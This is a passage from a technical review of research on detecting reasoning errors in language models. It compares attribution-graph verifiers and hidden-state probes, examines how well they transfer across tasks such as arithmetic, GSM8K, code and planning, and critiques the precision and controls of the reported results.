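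They also trained probes on the hidden states, but these did surprisingly badly, with AUROCs between 53 and 56 on all three tasks. On Boolean expressions and GSM8K, both kinds of probe worked best at layer 0, the token embeddings, which the model produces before any reasoning. A probe on the average embedding can learn little more than which words a step contains. Other researchers have obtained much stronger results from hidden states, so CRV's lead over these probes is weak evidence that graphs contain information hidden states lack. Zhao and colleagues did not report how well the probes transferred either.

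### Accuracy on the other tasks

Each row of the table is a CRV classifier with different training data, and each column is a test set.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

The Boolean and arithmetic classifiers transferred to each other moderately well. The Boolean classifier kept 46% of the arithmetic classifier's margin over chance on arithmetic, and the arithmetic classifier kept 45% of the Boolean classifier's margin on Boolean expressions. Transfer to and from GSM8K was worse. The arithmetic classifier kept 35% of the GSM8K classifier's margin on GSM8K, and the GSM8K classifier kept 12% of the arithmetic classifier's margin on arithmetic. Transfer between Boolean expressions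 and GSM8K scored below 50 in both directions.

On arithmetic and GSM8K, the energy score, which requires no labels, did better than any classifier trained on a different task. A transferred classifier beat the best baseline only on Boolean expressions, by 2.8 points, and that test set is too small for the difference to be meaningful.

### How precise the figures are

The uncertainty of an AUROC depends mainly on the size of the rarer class. The Boolean test set is a random fifth of the data, so it has about 25,000 steps but only about 50 wrong ones. The standard error is about 4 points by the usual approximation. The GSM8K classifier's 45.77 on Boolean expressions is therefore consistent with chance and does not show a reversed error pattern. The arithmetic classifier's 61.58 is probably better than chance, but its true value could easily be 55 or 68.

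FPR@95 is even less stable on this test set because it depends on how the classifier scores the two or three wrong steps that are hardest to detect. When Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders further on chat data, CRV's AUROC on Boolean expressions barely changed (75.87 to 76.04), but its FPR@95 improved from 79 to 67.

The arithmetic results are firmer evidence. With about 370 wrong steps in the test set, the standard error is 1 to 1.5 points, so the drops from 92 to 70 with Boolean training and to 55 with GSM8K training are too large to be due to chance. The paper does not give the size of the GSM8K test set. If it was also a fifth of the data, it contained about 115 wrong steps, and the standard error is nearly 3 points. The drop from 70 to 57 would still be clear, but the Boolean-trained classifier's score of 44 would be only about two standard errors below chance.

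These estimates cover only sampling error in the test data. Training data vary too, and the Boolean classifier learned from only about 200 wrong steps, compared with about 1,500 for the arithmetic one, so part of the difference between rows may come from the amount of training data. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues would have had to train all three classifiers on the same number of errors.

### Other explanations for the drop

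Label noise especially affects GSM8K. The judge and humans agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.26) on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, but this figure overstates the noise in the final synthetic labels, which exclude the disputed steps after a first error and were also checked by the program. The GSM8K labels had no such check, and Zhao and colleagues reviewed many of them by hand but give no agreement figure.

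When errors are rare, even a fairly reliable judge can distort the results. If it marked 3.3% of all GSM8K steps as wrong when they were right, half of the steps labelled wrong would be mislabelled. A detector with an AUROC of 90 on genuine errors would then appear to score 70, because it would rank the mislabelled half no better than chance. This noise would also weaken any classifier trained on GSM8K. But it could not explain the whole drop, because under the same assumption, the arithmetic classifier's score of 57 on GSM8K would correspond to 64 on genuine errors, still far below 90.

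The decision trees may cause some of the loss. Suppose that wrong steps have more active features than right ones in both arithmetic and GSM8K, but that GSM8K texts are twice as long. A threshold learned on arithmetic would put nearly every GSM8K step on the same side, so the count would be of little use for ranking them, even though wrong steps still have higher counts. A shift in a verifier's inputs can therefore lower AUROC, unlike a uniform shift in its final scores. Rescaling each input within each task might restore some accuracy without labels from the new task.

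Zhao and colleagues compared several classifiers within each task but reported transfer only for gradient-boosted trees. Logistic regression did better than the trees on GSM8K (73.8) and Boolean expressions (76.4), and slightly worse on arithmetic (89.5). A random forest scored only 61.7 on Boolean expressions. Changing the classifier altered the Boolean score by as much as changing the training task from Boolean to arithmetic did. A transfer table for logistic regression would help show how much of the drop between tasks is specific to trees.

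Similarity of format also explains the pattern of transfer at least as well as similarity of subject. Detectors trained on arithmetic transferred slightly better to Boolean expressions than to GSM8K, even though arithmetic and GSM8K both involve calculating with numbers and Boolean expressions contain none. Arithmetic and Boolean expressions share nested parentheses, a prompt and a labelling procedure. They also share a type of error, since a model can misapply the order of operations in either. Errors in word problems presumably come more often from misreading the story, so a real difference in error signatures is still a reasonable explanation. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the others because format, labels and error type all change together.

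All three tasks are mathematics or logic with short solutions and definite answers, so the experiment does not directly test transfer to law, medicine or open-ended argument. Failure between tasks this similar makes transfer to more distant ones seem less likely, but a verifier trained on two kinds of expression and one set of school problems had little variety to learn from.

### Pooled training

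A single classifier trained on all three datasets scored close to the specialised classifiers on arithmetic (90.51 against 92.47) and GSM8K (70.62 against 70.17). Zhao and colleagues suggest that GSM8K may have benefited from the synthetic data, but the gain is less than half a point, well within sampling error, and the other two metrics got slightly worse. On Boolean expressions the pooled classifier lost almost 11 points, possibly because some 200 Boolean errors had little weight among roughly 2,000 from the other tasks.

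As in the toy model, good scores don't show that the tasks share a signature, because the pool always included training data from the task used for testing. Leaving each task out of the pool in turn would have been a better test and, with three datasets, would have required only three more classifiers.

The best-supported finding is that, in practice, a CRV classifier as built needs labelled errors from the task on which it will be used. Without them, a simple energy score is usually the better choice. The moderate transfer between Boolean expressions and arithmetic is also well supported, since the score of 69.59 is more than ten standard errors above chance. At least part of the signal is therefore common to those two tasks, which counts against the strongest reading of "domain-specific". Zhao and colleagues also corrected a faulty trace by switching off a multiplication feature, but an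 intervention on one arithmetic problem cannot show whether errors elsewhere have the same cause.

### The same programs in three languages

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose team included the CRV paper's first author, applied the method to computer code. The team asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to solve a set of basic programming tasks in Python, and then the same tasks translated into Java and C++. Each line of code counted as a step, and GPT-4o judged whether it was correct. This is a cleaner test than the original because the tasks, the model and the judge stayed the same, while only the programming language and the mistakes the model tends to make in it changed.

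| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.89 | 55.42 (Java), 53.18 (C++) | 51.42 |
| Java | 68.06 | 62.15 (Python), 58.74 (C++) | 57.52 |
| C++ | 72.21 | 59.33 (Java), 57.10 (Python) | 59.07 |

Transfer varied widely. The Python classifier kept two thirds of the available margin over chance on Java, while the C++ classifier kept about a tenth on Python. He and colleagues describe this as robust generalisation and conclude that code errors share universal structural faults. Their evidence is that every transferred classifier beat a baseline that uses the probability of the model's top next token. But the margins over the strongest baseline for each language are mostly small, and the Python classifier did worse on C++ than a score that requires no training.

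These numbers look much like those of the first CRV study, yet the two papers draw nearly opposite conclusions. In both, a classifier from another domain usually did better than chance and much worse than one trained on the right data. The stronger claim of universality is hard to reconcile with the results on Python. If errors had the same signature in every language, the classifier trained on Java should not score more than 24 points below the one trained on Python when both are tested on Python. Rarity of errors is a less plausible explanation here. Scores that ranked lines at about chance had an AUPR of about 25 on Python and 40 on Java, which implies that GPT-4o marked roughly a quarter of the Python lines and two fifths of the Java lines as wrong.

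The plots in the two papers don't agree either. When Zhao and colleagues reduced their graph features to two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense cluster inside a wider cloud of correct ones. They interpret the outer part of the cloud as a region that only sound computation reaches. On GSM8K, however, correct steps outnumbered incorrect ones by 14 to 1, and a much smaller sample will usually cover a smaller area even if it comes from the same distribution. He and colleagues describe the reverse, with correct lines clustered inside a broader spread of incorrect ones, but present it as consistent with the earlier finding.

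### Do graph features differ in the same direction?

Researchers can look for a shared signature of error without training a classifier by checking whether each graph feature changes in the same direction across datasets when the model is wrong. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for question answering that requires a model to combine facts from several retrieved passages. They built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of the datasets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

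In all three, graphs for correct answers had longer chains of influence, denser connections and less dependence on a single hub than graphs for wrong answers, which were shallower and more fragmented. Similar differences appeared in a second model, Qwen 3 8B. When only some of the passages were relevant, wrong answers were associated with weaker processing of the question in the early layers and more direct reliance on retrieved text.

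This is the most favourable evidence so far that errors on different datasets can share a graph signature. But the datasets all test whether a model can link facts across passages, so they resemble one another more than GSM8K resembles Boolean logic. Guo and colleagues had another language model label whole answers rather than steps, and they trained a separate detector for each dataset. On average these detectors were 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right, but the researchers did not test any of them on another dataset. Features that differ in the same direction are a good sign for transfer, but a detector can still fail if their typical values shift between datasets.

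Graphs can also describe the written reasoning instead of the computation behind it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) links the parts of a trace into a graph and predicts from its structure whether the trace is correct. This kind of verifier can process traces from any model, so the study could test transfer between models, which a CRV classifier does not allow. Trained on traces from a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the verifier reached an F1 of 50.0% on MiMo-7B-RL, a model trained by reinforcement learning. A version trained on MiMo's own traces reached 51.5%, so changing the model lowered F1 by only 1.5 points. However, both scores are modest, and a weak detector has little accuracy to lose. The comparison also doesn't show how the verifier would perform on a new subject.

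### Circuit overlap between probes

Attribution graphs usually explain why a model is about to write a particular token. At the end of a reasoning step, that token may be a line break or the number of the next step, so the graph could leave out features that represent whether the step was right. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trained a linear probe for a concept and built graphs that traced back the features that raised or lowered the probe's score. They did this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and a concept they call reasoning.

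For truthfulness in Gemma, the two kinds of graph shared about 190 features, while about 168 appeared only in the probe's graph and 297 only in the next-token graph. Switching off the features found only in the next-token graph changed the model's next token every time but left the truthfulness score at about 42. Switching off those found only in the probe's graph lowered the score to 30, and switching off the shared features lowered it to 3. So a graph built from the next token misses some of the features behind the truthfulness score, though the shared features mattered most here. The features missing from the next-token graph mattered much more for toxicity, where switching them off cut the score from 103 to 41.

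Palit and colleagues then compared the probe graphs for truthfulness and reasoning, which they considered the most closely related pair. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in at least one), stayed below 0.07 for every combination of layers. In the last layers, the graphs shared fewer than 40 features, while about 460 belonged only to the reasoning graph and 250 only to the truthfulness graph. The two probes thus appear to rely on largely separate circuits.

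Low overlap between graphs does not by itself indicate different concepts, because graphs for the same concept also overlapped little from one prompt to another. Some of the separation may also come from how the probe directions were prepared. According to the main text, they were adjusted to be perpendicular to one another, but according to the appendix, the graphs used the unadjusted directions.

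The reasoning probe isn't an error detector either. It separates HotpotQA questions, which require several facts, from TriviaQA questions, which require one. It would not score a wrong multi-step answer lower than a right one unless the two happened to differ in some other way. One of the features that distinguished its graphs responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which suggests that the probe partly recognises how the questions are worded. The truthfulness probe separates true from false statements about topics such as cities and translations. The two probes are nearly independent, which is no evidence for or against a common signature for reasoning errors.

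In a test closer to transfer, the same study trained a model to predict a probe's accuracy at each layer from 35 graph statistics, then applied it to a concept left out of training. In Gemma, predicted and actual accuracy had rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. Depth probably accounts for part of this, since a baseline using only the layer number reached 0.59 once average differences between concepts were removed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the correlations for left-out concepts ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. Palit and colleagues attribute the failure to the smaller model's 16 layers and to weaker structural differences between its concepts, so a graph statistic that transfers between tasks in one model may not in another.

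## Experiments on hidden-state probes across tasks

The hidden-state probes that Zhao and colleagues compared with CRV barely beat chance even on their own training tasks. Other researchers have built much more accurate probes, which makes any loss of accuracy on a new task easier to see. Some of these probes lose nearly all their accuracy when the task changes, but one trained only on mathematics found wrong steps in travel plans and meeting schedules. The probes differ in both design and task, and the design differences explain much of the variation in these results.

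### How researchers build a probe

When Llama 3.1 8B writes a 200-token solution, it produces 6,400 hidden states, one for each token at each layer. Anyone building a probe has to choose which hidden states to use, what kind of classifier to train on them, and what the classifier should predict.

The simplest token to probe is the last one in the response or step, because a language model processes text left to right and that token's vector can draw on everything before it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that when an answer is embedded in prose, it is better to probe the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In Mistral 7B Instruct, this change raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, it added only 0.02 on TriviaQA. A reasoning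 step often has no single answer token, so in *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) use every token in the step. When they replaced the features of one token at a time with an average, the final token had the largest effect in about 40% of steps.

Researchers usually probe several layers and keep the one that works best on the training data. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested nine models and found the best layer anywhere from a quarter of the way up (Phi 3.5 mini) to almost the top (Qwen 2.5 1.5B). The best layer can also depend on the data. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, probed OPT 6.7B for whether a statement is true. For sentences built from templates, layer 20 of 32 gave the best accuracy, 71%, compared with 64% for the last layer. For sentences the model had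 written itself, the last layer reached 64% and layer 20 only 60%. A layer chosen in one domain may therefore be a poor choice in another, even if a different layer has a good signal there.

Most probes are logistic regressions, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector. More complex classifiers often perform little better on the training task. Yuan and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.955 with logistic regression and 0.944 with a small neural network. *CLUE*, a method from Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), has no trained weights. It measures how the hidden states change between the start and end of a model's reasoning, averages this change separately over correct and wrong traces, and assigns a new trace to the nearer average. The method is similar to the mean-shift detector in the toy model.

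ReProbe uses a more elaborate probe. Its most accurate version takes the hidden states of all layers at every token of a step and compresses them with a linear layer. A single transformer layer then combines information across the tokens, and a small classifier scores the average of the resulting vectors. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than a typical PRM.

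The choice of label matters at least as much. Yuan and colleagues label a whole trace by its final answer, while Ni and colleagues label each step. A probe trained on final-answer labels can do well by predicting whether the model will solve the problem, without locating any errors. A high AUROC for whole answers therefore does not guarantee that a probe can check individual steps.

### Ten datasets and a confidence baseline

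Orgad and colleagues ran the first broad test of transfer, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their ten datasets included trivia, mathematics, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a linear probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most pairs of training and test datasets scored above 0.5, which looked like evidence for a general signal of truth.

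Orgad and colleagues then took the AUROC of the transferred probes and subtracted that of a detector that needs no training. This detector uses the lowest logit in the answer, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. Most of the apparent transfer vanished, because the transferred probes rarely beat this simple measure of confidence. The main exceptions were probes transferred between datasets that require similar skills, such as among three sets of factual questions and among three sets that test common sense. The researchers concluded that models have several skill-specific representations of truthfulness.

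The test favoured transfer in two ways, which makes the weak result more convincing. The researchers chose the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset, which would be impossible in a domain without labels. They also reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that scored 0.3 would count as 0.7, even though in use it would mostly flag correct answers.

The subtraction is a good test of whether a transferred probe is worth using, but a weaker test of what the hidden states have in common. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch different errors, and combining them would then work better than using either one alone. A probe might also have learned to measure the model's confidence. If so, the datasets would share a signal, but one that can be measured without access to hidden states. Only one of the ten datasets was mathematics, and the labels were for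 whole answers, so the experiment is more relevant to factual errors than to faulty reasoning.

### From mathematics to logic and science questions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that write long chains of thought, in which they often reach an answer, recheck it and try again. The researchers split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" so that every part contained one intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted these answers and marked them right or wrong. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part.

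The table gives AUROCs for a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and KnowLogic is a set of synthetic multiple-choice logic problems.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| The test dataset itself | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

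The MATH probe transferred to logic better than its drop from 0.84 to 0.63 suggests. A probe trained on logic reached only 0.67 there, so the MATH probe achieved about three quarters of that probe's margin over chance. The GSM8K probe achieved about a third. The logic probe did well on all three mathematics sets, and on AIME it matched the probe trained on AIME.

Zhang and colleagues describe transfer between logic and mathematics as unstable, which is a fair description of the probes' calibration but seems too pessimistic about how well they rank answers. A probe is well calibrated if, among answers to which it assigns an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% are correct. On MATH, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 0.03 for the probe trained on MATH and 0.19 for the logic probe. The logic probe's gap on AIME was 0.31. The researchers used their probe to decide when a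 model could stop reasoning, but with gaps this large, a fixed threshold for stopping would be unreliable.

Of the four causes of failure, a shift in scores is the easiest to fix. Servedio and colleagues found a clear case in sentences that OPT itself had written. Using the best threshold, about 0.89, raised the last-layer probe's accuracy from 64% to 73%.

Yuan and colleagues report much weaker transfer. They trained a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last token in 100 solutions to MATH problems, then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its AUROC was 0.54 to 0.55, which they compare with 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on ARC. They conclude that errors in the two domains lie in different directions. However, the range for the ARC probes combines cross-validation scores with scores on held-out questions.

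| Probe tested on ARC | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ARC, cross-validation | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Trained on ARC, held-out questions | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Trained on MATH | 0.54 | 0.55 |

On held-out questions, the smaller model's ARC probe did no better than its MATH probe. The signal on ARC was weak with either probe, so this model provides no evidence that the direction changed. The only evidence comes from the 7B model, where the gap between the two probes was 0.14. Yuan and colleagues do not state how many ARC questions they used, so it's hard to know how precise that gap is.

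The MATH probe may also have relied on a shortcut, which was to detect solutions that had been cut off. The researchers limited the length of each solution, and one that reached the limit before giving an answer would count as wrong. A probe on the last token could easily recognise such cases. They would presumably be rare on ARC, where solutions are shorter, so a probe that depended on them would do badly there.

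### Transfer among 25 tasks

The largest transfer experiment covers 25 tasks, made up of GSM8K, yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were once difficult for language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) sorts the tasks into six types of reasoning, such as arithmetic, logical and spatial.

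They labelled hidden states in an unusual way:

1. The model answers a question with a chain of thought, and the researchers save its hidden state at every token it writes.
2. The model then receives the same question with an instruction to give only the answer.
3. Just before it answers, the researchers replace the hidden state at the end of the prompt with one of the saved states.
4. If the model now gives the right answer, the saved state counts as "recovering", and otherwise as "failed".

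The researchers trained a linear probe on each of the 25 tasks to predict this label from a single hidden state, then applied each probe to the other 24 tasks, giving 600 pairs of training and test tasks.

| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The training task, new questions | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task of the same type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| A task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |
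| Pairs of tasks above 0.5 | 587 of 600 | 587 of 600 |

The probes clearly share something, because about half of the pairs would fall below 0.5 if the tasks had nothing in common. But the overlap is limited, since the Llama probes kept 44% of their margin over chance across reasoning types. In the toy model, a fall from 0.84 to 0.65 corresponds to directions about 67° apart.

Probes transferred worst to and from arithmetic. In Llama, average transfer was 0.55 to 0.60 from arithmetic to each of the other types, 0.55 to 0.63 in the opposite direction, and 0.62 to 0.75 among the other five types. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a probe on mathematics, the source of most step labels, and use it elsewhere.

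But the label does not record whether a reasoning step is right. In the trace at the start of the report, "5 + 9 = 14" is a correct step, yet its hidden state would count as failed if it did not contain enough to produce the final answer, 147. A state can also count as recovering even though its trace ends in a wrong answer. The probes may therefore detect how close the model is to the answer, which could look similar in many tasks even if errors do not.

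Replacing the hidden state also greatly reduces accuracy. Llama answered 46% of the questions correctly without a chain of thought or any replacement, but only 17% of the saved states led to a correct answer. Some of those that did may simply have preserved an answer the model already had. The 25-task matrix is good evidence that hidden states share structure across tasks, but only indirect evidence about whether errors share a common signature.

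### ReProbe: from mathematics to planning

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from Ni and colleagues, who directly tested how well wrong steps can be detected. They used Qwen 3 8B to generate three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from the mathematics collection of Lightman and colleagues. A judge model, given the correct answer, then marked every step. In one version the judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and in another it was Qwen 3 8B itself.

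The test sets cover mathematics, planning and question answering. The planning tasks are to plan a trip through several cities, schedule a day of meetings in different places, or find a meeting time that suits everyone. DeepSeek-R1 graded the steps in all the test sets. The table gives AUPR for the best ReProbe, which was trained on hidden states and the model's own labels, and for the PRM with the highest overall average, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on steps where a judge and rollouts agreed. The last two columns show what fraction of the gap between chance and a perfect score each verifier closed.

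| Test set | Chance | ReProbe | PRM | ReProbe, share of possible gain | PRM, share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.173 | 0.558 | 0.531 | 47% | 43% |
| GSM8K | 0.061 | 0.673 | 0.702 | 65% | 68% |
| ProofNet (proofs) | 0.153 | 0.264 | 0.310 | 13% | 19% |
| Trips | 0.524 | 0.799 | 0.711 | 58% | 39% |
| Meetings | 0.588 | 0.819 | 0.757 | 56% | 41% |
| Calendar | 0.486 | 0.785 | 0.745 | 58% | 50% |
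| StrategyQA | 0.116 | 0.381 | 0.334 | 30% | 25% |
| ScienceQA | 0.125 | 0.553 | 0.429 | 49% | 35% |
| **Mean, mathematics** | 0.129 | 0.498 | 0.514 | 42% | 44% |
| **Mean, other domains** | 0.368 | 0.667 | 0.595 | 47% | 36% |

ReProbe's raw AUPR is higher outside mathematics than within it because about half of the steps in the planning tasks are wrong, which raises the chance level. Its score is 3.9 times chance on mathematics and 1.8 times chance in the other domains, but this ratio understates its performance in the other domains, where even a perfect detector could reach only 2.7 times chance. As a share of the possible gain over chance, ReProbe did slightly better outside mathematics (47% against 42%).

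That measure is too generous, because the same detector achieves a larger share of the possible gain when errors are more common. In the toy model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.86 would achieve 47% of the possible gain if 13% of steps were wrong, and 72% if 53% were wrong. The same conversion gives ReProbe an AUROC of about 0.83 on MATH and 0.79 on planning. By this estimate, the probe was slightly less accurate on planning than on MATH, but the drop was much smaller than for most of the linear probes when they changed domain.

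Output confidence does not explain the result. The best training-free score had a mean AUPR of 0.418 in the other domains, only slightly above chance. ReProbe therefore passes a test similar to the one that most of Orgad and colleagues' probes failed, although that study used a stronger version of the baseline, restricted to the answer tokens.

ReProbe also could not have done this well just by recognising failed traces. Qwen 3 8B solved only 8% of the trip problems at the first attempt. A detector that identified every failed trace but could not tell the correct steps in it from the incorrect ones would have an AUPR of about 0.57 on trips, far below ReProbe's 0.80. ReProbe might have benefited from knowing a step's position, since mistakes in a plan tend to carry over into later steps, but Ni and colleagues did not compare it with a detector that uses position alone.

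Ni and colleagues used 200 examples from the question-answering sets (GSM8K, StrategyQA and ScienceQA), along with some of the training data, to decide which version of the probe to keep during training, so only planning was entirely unseen. The planning results are at least as good as the others, so this overlap weakens the case for transfer only slightly.

ReProbe's lead over PRMs is less secure. In the other three models that Ni and colleagues tested, its mean AUPR outside mathematics exceeded the best PRM's by only 0.003 (Phi-4), 0.007 (Qwen 3 1.7B) and 0.026 (Qwen 3 32B). Two of these models reasoned in their native style, without numbered steps, so the researchers treated each sentence as a step. The probe for Phi-4 used attention weights and logits instead of hidden states. The evidence that a small probe can match a large PRM in a new domain is stronger than the evidence that it can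 reliably beat one.

Ni and colleagues count ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics proofs, as in-domain, yet ReProbe did far worse there than on travel planning. Although both are mathematics, the proofs may be quite unlike the training problems. The test labels are also doubtful, because DeepSeek-R1, the judge, agreed with human annotators on only 87% of ProofNet steps. By its count, about 82% of the steps are correct, so a judge that approved every step would do nearly as well. On planning, agreement was 91% to 96% with about half of the steps wrong, which is much stronger evidence that the labels are reliable.

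Ni and colleagues did not train a probe on planning tasks for comparison, so it isn't known how much of the available signal ReProbe detected there.

### Which design choices matter

Most of these studies differ in several ways at once. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes by comparing 19 kinds of probe input under the same conditions. They used seven datasets, grouped by answer format (short answer, yes or no, and multiple choice). The table shows mean AUROCs for linear probes on Qwen 3 8B, each tested on datasets it was not trained on.

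| Input to the probe | Same answer format | Different answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt relative to the model's own text | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Highest token probability, averaged | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| "Internal Variance" | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Probes on hidden states and attention transferred well between subjects such as trivia and school science when the questions called for the same kind of answer, but they lost most of their margin over chance when the format changed. The drop is not purely an effect of format, because a new format usually brings a new kind of task. Yes-or-no questions such as those in StrategyQA, for example, often require several inferences. Still, the drop fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose graph classifiers also transferred best between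 tasks with the same layout.

Internal Variance lost almost no accuracy when tested on other datasets. It consists of only three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model is uncertain. A probe with three inputs can learn far fewer peculiarities of its training dataset than one with 4,096. However, Internal Variance was less accurate on the training dataset, scoring 0.76 averaged over models, compared with 0.82 for the last-token hidden state.

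Recommending Internal Variance everywhere would be premature. The ranking of the inputs changed substantially in a second model, Gemma 3 12B. The two layer measures were also unstable on their own, and probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The models also mostly answered without a chain of thought. When Srey and colleagues asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, most probes became less accurate, and longer reasoning restored only part of the loss. So results from direct answers may not hold for reasoning traces.

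The studies seem to disagree about complex classifiers. Srey and colleagues found that small neural networks generally transferred worse than linear probes. Ni and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced ReProbe's transformer with a linear layer that scores each token separately. The linear version lost 0.07 of AUPR on mathematics and 0.16 elsewhere, and nearly all of the second loss was on planning:

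| Version of the probe | Trips | Meetings | Calendar | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, scores whole steps | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Transformer, scores single tokens | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Linear, scores single tokens | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Chance | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On average, ReProbe's linear probe did no better than chance on planning, which brings ReProbe's results much closer to those of the other studies. Linear probes trained on mathematics or arithmetic also transferred poorly to ARC in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, and to other kinds of reasoning in Mehrafarin and Konstas's. The contrast between weak and strong transfer therefore partly reflects the difference between linear probes on single tokens and a transformer that processes a whole step. However, the linear version of ReProbe lost nothing on StrategyQA and ScienceQA, and the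 simple probes of Zhang and colleagues transferred well from logic to mathematics.

The amount of training data may explain why more complex probes helped in one study and hurt in the other. Srey and colleagues trained each probe on roughly 800 to 1,000 answers from one dataset. With so few examples and thousands of inputs, a flexible classifier can memorise accidental patterns. Ni and colleagues had about 32,000 traces with several labelled steps each. The networks' inputs also differed. Srey and colleagues' networks received a single fixed list of numbers, while ReProbe's transformer could combine information from different tokens. Srey and colleagues did not test a transformer, so one might still transfer well between their datasets.

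Ni and colleagues also controlled the format more closely than most. For every task, Qwen 3 8B and Phi-4 received the same instructions to write numbered, one-line steps and state the result of each. A travel plan and an algebra problem therefore looked more alike than their subjects would suggest. It isn't clear how well the same probe would do on plans written as ordinary paragraphs. The results from the two models that reasoned without numbered steps are mildly encouraging, but the researchers trained new probes for those models instead of testing a probe trained on one format on the other.

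Varying the training questions seems to help even when the subject stays the same. Ni and colleagues trained one probe on 2,000 similar mathematics problems and another on 2,000 chosen to differ as much as possible. The varied set raised mean AUPR from 0.354 to 0.388 on mathematics and from 0.525 to 0.578 in the other domains. Scores rose sharply on planning but fell from 0.377 to 0.271 on StrategyQA. Still, the overall improvement supports the idea that a broader training set makes it harder for a probe to rely on the quirks of one kind of problem.

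The source of the training labels mattered less than one might expect. Outside mathematics, ReProbe scored 0.667 when trained on Qwen 3 8B's own labels and 0.639 when trained on DeepSeek-R1's, even though DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the test labels. The probe's success in new domains therefore can't be due to having learned DeepSeek-R1's labeling patterns.

Pooling very different datasets did not guarantee a useful probe. Srey and colleagues trained probes on all seven of their datasets, then used them to check individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. On Qwen 3 8B, the pooled probes with compact inputs such as Internal Variance were among the best methods. On Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, scores that need no training were often as good or better, much as Orgad and colleagues had found with single datasets. Srey and colleagues also passed one model's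 claims through a second model and applied the pooled probes to the second model's hidden states. Accuracy was often similar to probing the original model, and occasionally higher. A developer without access to the original model's hidden states might therefore be able to use a probe, although the results depended on the choice of second model.

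## Controls: does the probe read errors, or difficulty, length and format?

A probe can separate right answers from wrong ones by measuring difficulty, length or format, even if it can't tell a sound step from a faulty one. Models fail more often on hard problems, and their failed traces are often longer than successful ones or end in an unusual format.

Suppose half of the problems in one domain are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. A probe that detects only whether a problem is hard would predict the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.77. The same probe would score 0.5 in another domain where the model solves 65% of both kinds. Because the probe detects only difficulty, this drop isn't evidence that errors leave a different pattern in the second domain.

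An error probe could rely on difficulty or length, because hidden states encode both. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes to predict a problem's difficulty from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *How Much is Left?* (2026) finds that hidden states encode how many tokens the model has yet to write. The paper's length probes transferred unevenly across datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on a dataset called Count had an average error of 229 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, compared with 172 for always guessing the median. A probe trained on a different dataset did better than guessing the median. An error probe that relied on length might therefore transfer well or badly depending on its training data.

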